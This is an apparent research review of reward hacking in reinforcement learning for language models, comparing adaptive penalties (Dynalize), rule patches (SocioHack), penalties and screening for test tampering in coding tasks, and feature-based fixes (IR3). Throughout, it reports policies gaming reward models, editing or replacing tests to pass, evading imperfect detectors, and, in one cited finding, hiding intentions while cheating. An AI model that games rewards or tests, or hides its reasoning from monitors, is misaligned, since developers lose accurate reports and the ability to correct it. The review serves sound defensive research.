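One of them, the proposer, runs every five training steps. It reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, along with the reward model's scores and the current list of penalties. It looks for faults in responses that scored above their group's average, because training already discourages the rest. If the same fault appears under at least two prompts, the proposer writes a short description of it. A further check discards descriptions that overlap with an existing penalty. Each run adds at most one new penalty to the list.

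The other model, the judge, is smaller and faster. It checks every training response against the whole list, and the reward becomes

$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x, y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list of penalties at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows fault $j$ and 0 otherwise. For example, a reply that scores 1.3 and shows two faults ends up with 0.3. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

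Baldo and colleagues use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, so normalization can't cancel the penalty's weight of 0.5. If one of 16 responses shows a fault, its advantage falls by 0.47. A penalty that all 16 incur has no effect, so it has to be added before every response shows the fault.

The experiments used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps on each of two tasks. For counselling, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. For creative writing, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on human preferences between stories. The outside benchmarks were MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

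| Measure | Counselling: reward model only | Counselling: Dynalize | Stories: reward model only | Stories: Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. With penalties, quality late in training was higher than at the unpenalized run's best checkpoint, so stopping that run early would not have done as well. With Dynalize, the counselling model still lost 0.12 points between its best checkpoint and step 200, compared with 0.32 without penalties. Some of that loss may be noise, because picking the best of many checkpoints partly selects for lucky scores.

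GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged both benchmarks, so its judgements might be biased towards responses without the faults it had named. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and these ratings showed a late advantage of 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. They report no such check for the stories.

The penalties mostly made the model sound less formulaic, but its counselling also improved somewhat in other ways. About half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure. The score on that criterion rose by 1.14 points, while scores on the four clinical and professional criteria rose by 0.19 to 0.35.

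### Twenty penalties for a counsellor

The proposer added 20 penalties during the counselling run. The table groups them by subject.

| Behaviour | Steps at which a penalty was added |
|---|---|
| Explaining at length why a technique or symptom matters | 25, 57, 102, 162, 177 |
| Convoluted questions, several questions at once, or a menu of options | 15, 37, 97 |
| Repeating the client's words back at length | 30, 117 |
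| Hedging before an observation or a question | 87, 112 |
| Reassuring the client that an exercise will be easy or needn't be perfect | 167, 182 |
| Opening with filler, commenting on the conversation, or overusing dashes | 47, 62, 152 |
| Crediting the client with an insight, jumping to future plans, or giving overly detailed instructions | 5, 72, 187 |

Many of these faults are harmless in a single reply, but they became a problem because the policy used them so often. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 faults. The average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. When the story-writing model was trained without penalties, nearly all of its stories contained the word "galactic" by the end, whatever the prompt.

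The counselling list also shows how hard it is to cover every variant of an exploit with one description. Five of the 20 penalties concern unrequested explanations, even though the proposer was told to avoid duplicates and a second check looked for them. The policy may have kept finding variants that earlier descriptions didn't cover, or the check may have missed the overlap. Overlapping penalties add up, so a long explanation that triggered all five would lose 2.5 points, more than anyone intended for one fault.

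About two thirds of the descriptions include the complaint that the behaviour makes replies longer. A single length penalty might therefore have produced part of the gain, but Baldo and colleagues did not compare Dynalize with one. Their main comparison shows that these penalties were better than none, but not whether the policy needed 20 of them.

New faults kept appearing in counselling, with 11 penalties added in the first 100 steps and nine in the next 100. Some of the later penalties targeted rarer behaviours, which disappeared within a few steps. In creative writing, the proposer wrote 11 different penalties in the first 100 steps and only four in the next 100. There it looks more as if the common exploits were running out, although a proposer whose job is to find faults may also find some that hardly matter.

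Baldo and colleagues did not test the effect of removing a penalty, but one removal happened by accident. In creative writing, a penalty on excessive length was added at step 25, later dropped off the list, and returned in revised form at step 45. The reward model apparently still gave long stories higher rewards after the penalty was gone. This is only one case, and a similar length penalty had been added at step 30, so the policy was never entirely free to write at any length.

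### Retraining the reward model on known exploits

Since the faults came from the reward model, Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair it. They took responses from the counselling run and paired high-scoring ones that showed none of the 20 faults with responses to the same prompt that showed at least one. They added the resulting 15,000 or so pairs to the original 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model.

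When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on the new reward model alone, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. A Dynalize run with the new reward model did better, but its proposer still found 15 faults to penalize. They describe these as mostly different from the original ones. Some were new, such as praising the client's insight or asking about an exercise the client hadn't tried yet, but at least six closely resemble old ones, including asking several questions at once. Retraining therefore failed to remove some of the exploits it targeted and still allowed others.

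One of the first new faults was overly short replies, such as a single word at the end of a conversation. The original penalties had mostly targeted long-winded replies, so the new training pairs may have pushed the reward model too far toward brevity. Fein and colleagues found a similar overcorrection in newer reward models that penalize padding.

The two reward models had almost identical accuracy on held-out preferences, 78.5% and 78.6%. Developers could not have told from that test that the new model could be exploited, or that the repair had changed anything.

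Baldo and colleagues also tried longer conversations, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated client. The reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, so it might have given repetitive replies lower scores. Quality still declined without penalties, and some of the same faults appeared, including stacked questions.

The counselling experiment is the best available evidence that patches can hide a faulty reward. With Dynalize running, the counselling model showed no problems on any measure, yet the reward model still scored bad counselling above good. The outside benchmark score also improved, so the patches did more than hide the fault. The failed retraining was only one attempt at a repair, and a different set of pairs might have worked better.

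### SocioHack: patches that address the wording

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied a much longer series of patches. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations that people had exploited and lawmakers or companies had later amended. A policy writes a plan for doing well under the rules, and a simulator scores the outcome. When a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, a language model writes a patch, which is added to the rules the policy reads in the next round.

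A plan that violates any patch gets zero reward, however good its outcome. Other plans get between 0 and 1 for their rank within the group, plus a bonus of 0.5, or 1 if they beat the best score so far. The larger bonus encourages the policy to keep searching for a better plan than its last successful exploit.

Liu and colleagues ran five of the regulation-based systems for 100 rounds each. Most systems reached their highest scores early, but the policies kept finding loopholes. They found 219 distinct loopholes in total, ranging from 12 in one system to 65 in another, and the model wrote 198 patches. Scores often fell later in training, so the patches reduced what the policy could gain. But many later plans kept an earlier exploit and reworded it to comply with the new rules, because the patches had addressed how a plan was worded or scored without blocking the exploit's underlying mechanism.

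In a separate test, Liu and colleagues multiplied the points deducted for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many known loopholes the policy eventually found. General guards did little better. On three of the rule systems, the policy found 70% of the known loopholes with no defence, between 67% and 73% with KL penalties of different strengths, and 57% with the best defence, which made sampling much less random.

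Across the 32 historical systems, a model in training found 61% of the known loopholes, while a model that read the new patches but whose parameters stayed fixed found 43%. A developer who tests patches by prompting a fixed model may therefore underestimate how easily a policy in training will get around them.

Two differences make patching harder in SocioHack than in Dynalize. SocioHack's policy reads the text of every patch, while the penalties in Dynalize affect the counsellor only through its reward. SocioHack's main reward also measures only success under the written rules, not whether the policy serves their purpose. Dynalize's reward model captured something about good counselling, so the counsellor still had something useful to optimize after the penalties removed some of the easy exploits. When a reward measures the wrong thing, adding rules can make it harder to earn without making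 the resulting behavior more worthwhile.

The experiment was limited to a simulator and to patches written by one language model, each in response to a particular exploit. A careful human drafter might have found the underlying mechanism sooner. The results show that quick, narrow patches can fail for a very long time, but not that every list of patches will.

### Countdown-Code: a penalty that carried over

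In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found a much better outcome with a single penalty. Their models play a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and submit a solution file and a test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. A model can pass without solving the original problem by editing the test or changing the problem. A separate program checks whether the original problem was solved, so the researchers can measure the true objective exactly.

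The cheating started in the training data. Khalifa and colleagues first trained their models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from an OpenAI model, and 1.2% of those solutions cheated. After reinforcement learning on the proxy, the most susceptible model, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96% of its responses. Many of the models they tested did not cheat when trained without the imitation stage.

They then subtracted a penalty $p$ of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for any response that passed by cheating. Cheating fell below 20%, and the share of problems the model really solved recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties worked better. Telling the model not to cheat reduced cheating faster, but the share of problems it really solved stayed near 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a strict one. Developers who measured only cheating would have preferred the instructions.

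The penalty's success is less surprising when its effect on the reward is written out. A response that fails the test normally hasn't solved the problem either, so the penalized reward equals

$$r = (1 - p)\, R_{\text{proxy}} + p\, R_{\text{true}}$$

A penalty of 0.75 therefore makes the true objective three quarters of the reward. Developers rarely have a guard that covers every possible exploit, as this one does. Khalifa and colleagues point out that in their game, a simple comparison of the files before and after can detect cheating without checking the answer. This makes the method easier to apply but no more general.

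Even with this penalty, the model had an incentive to cheat on problems it couldn't solve, because cheating still earned $1 - p$ while an honest failure earned nothing. If one response in a group cheats and all the others fail honestly, the size of the penalty cancels out under standard GRPO, as the weight on brevity did, apart from the effect of a small format reward. This may explain why some cheating remained.

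The effect did carry over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and had another model look for solutions written only to pass the visible tests. These made up 38% of the solutions that passed those tests when training included no penalty, and 15% with the largest penalty. On LeetCode problems, the share fell from 14% to 3%. The penalty applied only to tampering in the number game, but it also reduced a different kind of cheating, the hard-coding of answers. The 15% on HumanEval was still higher than the 3% measured before any of this training.

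Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, the best result in the comparison. The proxy was still just as easy to exploit, but the model never learned the exploit. This fix depended on knowing where the cheating came from. Two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, which cleaning the imitation data can't prevent.

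### Penalties, filtering and changes to the advantage

Other coding experiments compare penalizing a response that a detector flags with other ways of handling it. In *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), Qwen3-4B learned to solve programming problems in an environment where it could replace the function that ran the tests. In every run without a guard, the model learned to replace that function within about 100 steps, and the resulting models cheated on 79% of their evaluation problems.

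Wong and colleagues tested a penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer, and screening, which leaves flagged responses out of the update. With a perfect detector, cheating was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

Screening was slightly weaker than the penalty because some responses replaced the test function and also solved the problem. These didn't count as cheating, so training continued to reinforce them, and replacing the function became more common. Under the penalty, a cheating response earned no more reward than an honest failure and stayed in the update, so training made it less likely whenever another response in the group solved the problem. This seems to have discouraged replacing the function at all, even in responses that solved the problem.

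Real detectors make mistakes, and those mistakes hurt performance more under penalties than under screening. A penalty takes away a wrongly flagged answer's reward, while screening only discards the answer. At similar detector accuracy, screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalized ones. But cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. The choice depends on whether a developer worries more about losing performance or about letting an exploit through.

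The penalty also has to be large enough to allow for the detector's errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the penalty is 1, and the detector mislabels one response in ten at random. Cheating earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ earns $s - 0.1$, because the detector also flags a tenth of honest responses. Cheating therefore earns more than an honest attempt on any problem the model solves less than 20% of the time. With a penalty above 1.25, cheating earns less even on problems the model can't solve. In one run with a 90% accurate detector, cheating that the detector missed still earned more than the average response, and training reinforced it.

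Policies may also have learned to avoid detection. In runs that used imperfect learned detectors and ended in cheating, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, responses became much longer, and the detector was less accurate on long responses. Wong and colleagues treat this evidence as suggestive because they had few runs. Such evasion would matter for methods like Dynalize, where the judge that applies the penalties is also the most obvious source of evidence that they work.

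Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that penalizing a model's visible reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found that cheating can stop temporarily without a guard. Their two small models also had access to the tests. At first the models tried to rewrite the tests, but mostly failed because their own solutions couldn't pass the new ones. They then went back to solving problems honestly for about 15 steps, before cheating again with a method that worked. A developer who added a guard just before the honest period would have credited the guard with this temporary improvement.

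Whether and when the models returned to cheating depended on how much reward they could earn without it. With easier problems, one of the two models never returned to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. The same guard against the same loophole may therefore work on easy training problems but fail on harder ones.

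Wu and Tang's remedy uses a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences about doing the work properly. A response that scores above its group's average in that direction loses reward before GRPO computes the advantages. The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini, with cheating measured while the loophole was open and correct solutions while it was closed.

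| Training with the loophole open | Cheating | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Shortcut score, subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| Shortcut score, multiplied | 24.9% | 12.0% |

The same model solved 15.2% when it trained without access to the tests. With the multiplying version, the model recovered most of that loss but still cheated a quarter of the time when it could.

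The difference between subtracting and multiplying probably has more to do with the size of the penalty than with its form. In this experiment, passing the tests earned 3.5 in total, and code that only compiled earned 0.5. With the coefficient of 2 that Wu and Tang used, a cheating response one standard deviation above its group's average still earns 1.5 under subtraction, more than an honest failure. Under multiplication it earns −1.6, less than an honest failure, and the method worked. At a coefficient of 1, multiplication would leave it with 0.9, and in that setting the model still cheated 84% of the time.

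### Patches and structural fixes

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers must move beyond "ad-hoc behavioral patches". It explains that any reward compresses many human values into a simple score, so different behaviours earn the same score, and a strong optimizer will find the easiest of them. The survey considers treating each exploit separately an unsustainable game of "whack-a-mole". It recommends more detailed rewards, tighter limits on optimization, and rewards that change as the policy changes.

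The coding experiments support part of this argument. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests would generally be simpler than their own method, and Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the files that check an answer read-only. When developers can close a loophole in the environment, doing so is better than penalizing its use. In another example, from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, a repetition penalty was needed only after a length reward had encouraged repetition.

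Counselling has no equivalent of a read-only file. The closest thing to a structural fix in that experiment was retraining the reward model, and the policy exploited the new one too, but the penalties improved scores on the outside benchmark with both reward models. Dynalize also fits both sides of the survey's distinction. Each penalty is an ad hoc patch, but the whole system is a reward that changes with the policy, which is one of the structural approaches the survey recommends.

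A structural fix can also include a guard term. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's responses before and after RLHF and trains a new reward model to explain the difference. It breaks the reward model's score into many features and looks for those that contribute unusually heavily to the score in known examples of reward hacking. It then continues training the policy with those features removed, penalized or held below a limit.

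In a synthetic test with a known true reward, ordinary training left a gap of 1.86 between the proxy and the true reward. A plain length penalty reduced the gap to 1.32, removing the suspect features reduced it to 0.62, and penalizing those features reduced it to 0.41. A constraint with an adjustable multiplier did almost as well, at 0.45. Finding the right features mattered much more than choosing between a fixed penalty and a constraint. The comparison with the length penalty somewhat favors the new method, which further trains a policy that has already completed RLHF.

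Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking to identify the features, so someone has to recognize the problem first. Dynalize can find problems that nobody has named, but only after they appear in the policy's responses, and it has to check every response throughout training. The survey is right that such patches don't repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues' benchmark results are still a good reason to use patches when no better reward is available, as long as developers don't take the patched policy's good behaviour as evidence that they can safely stop patching.
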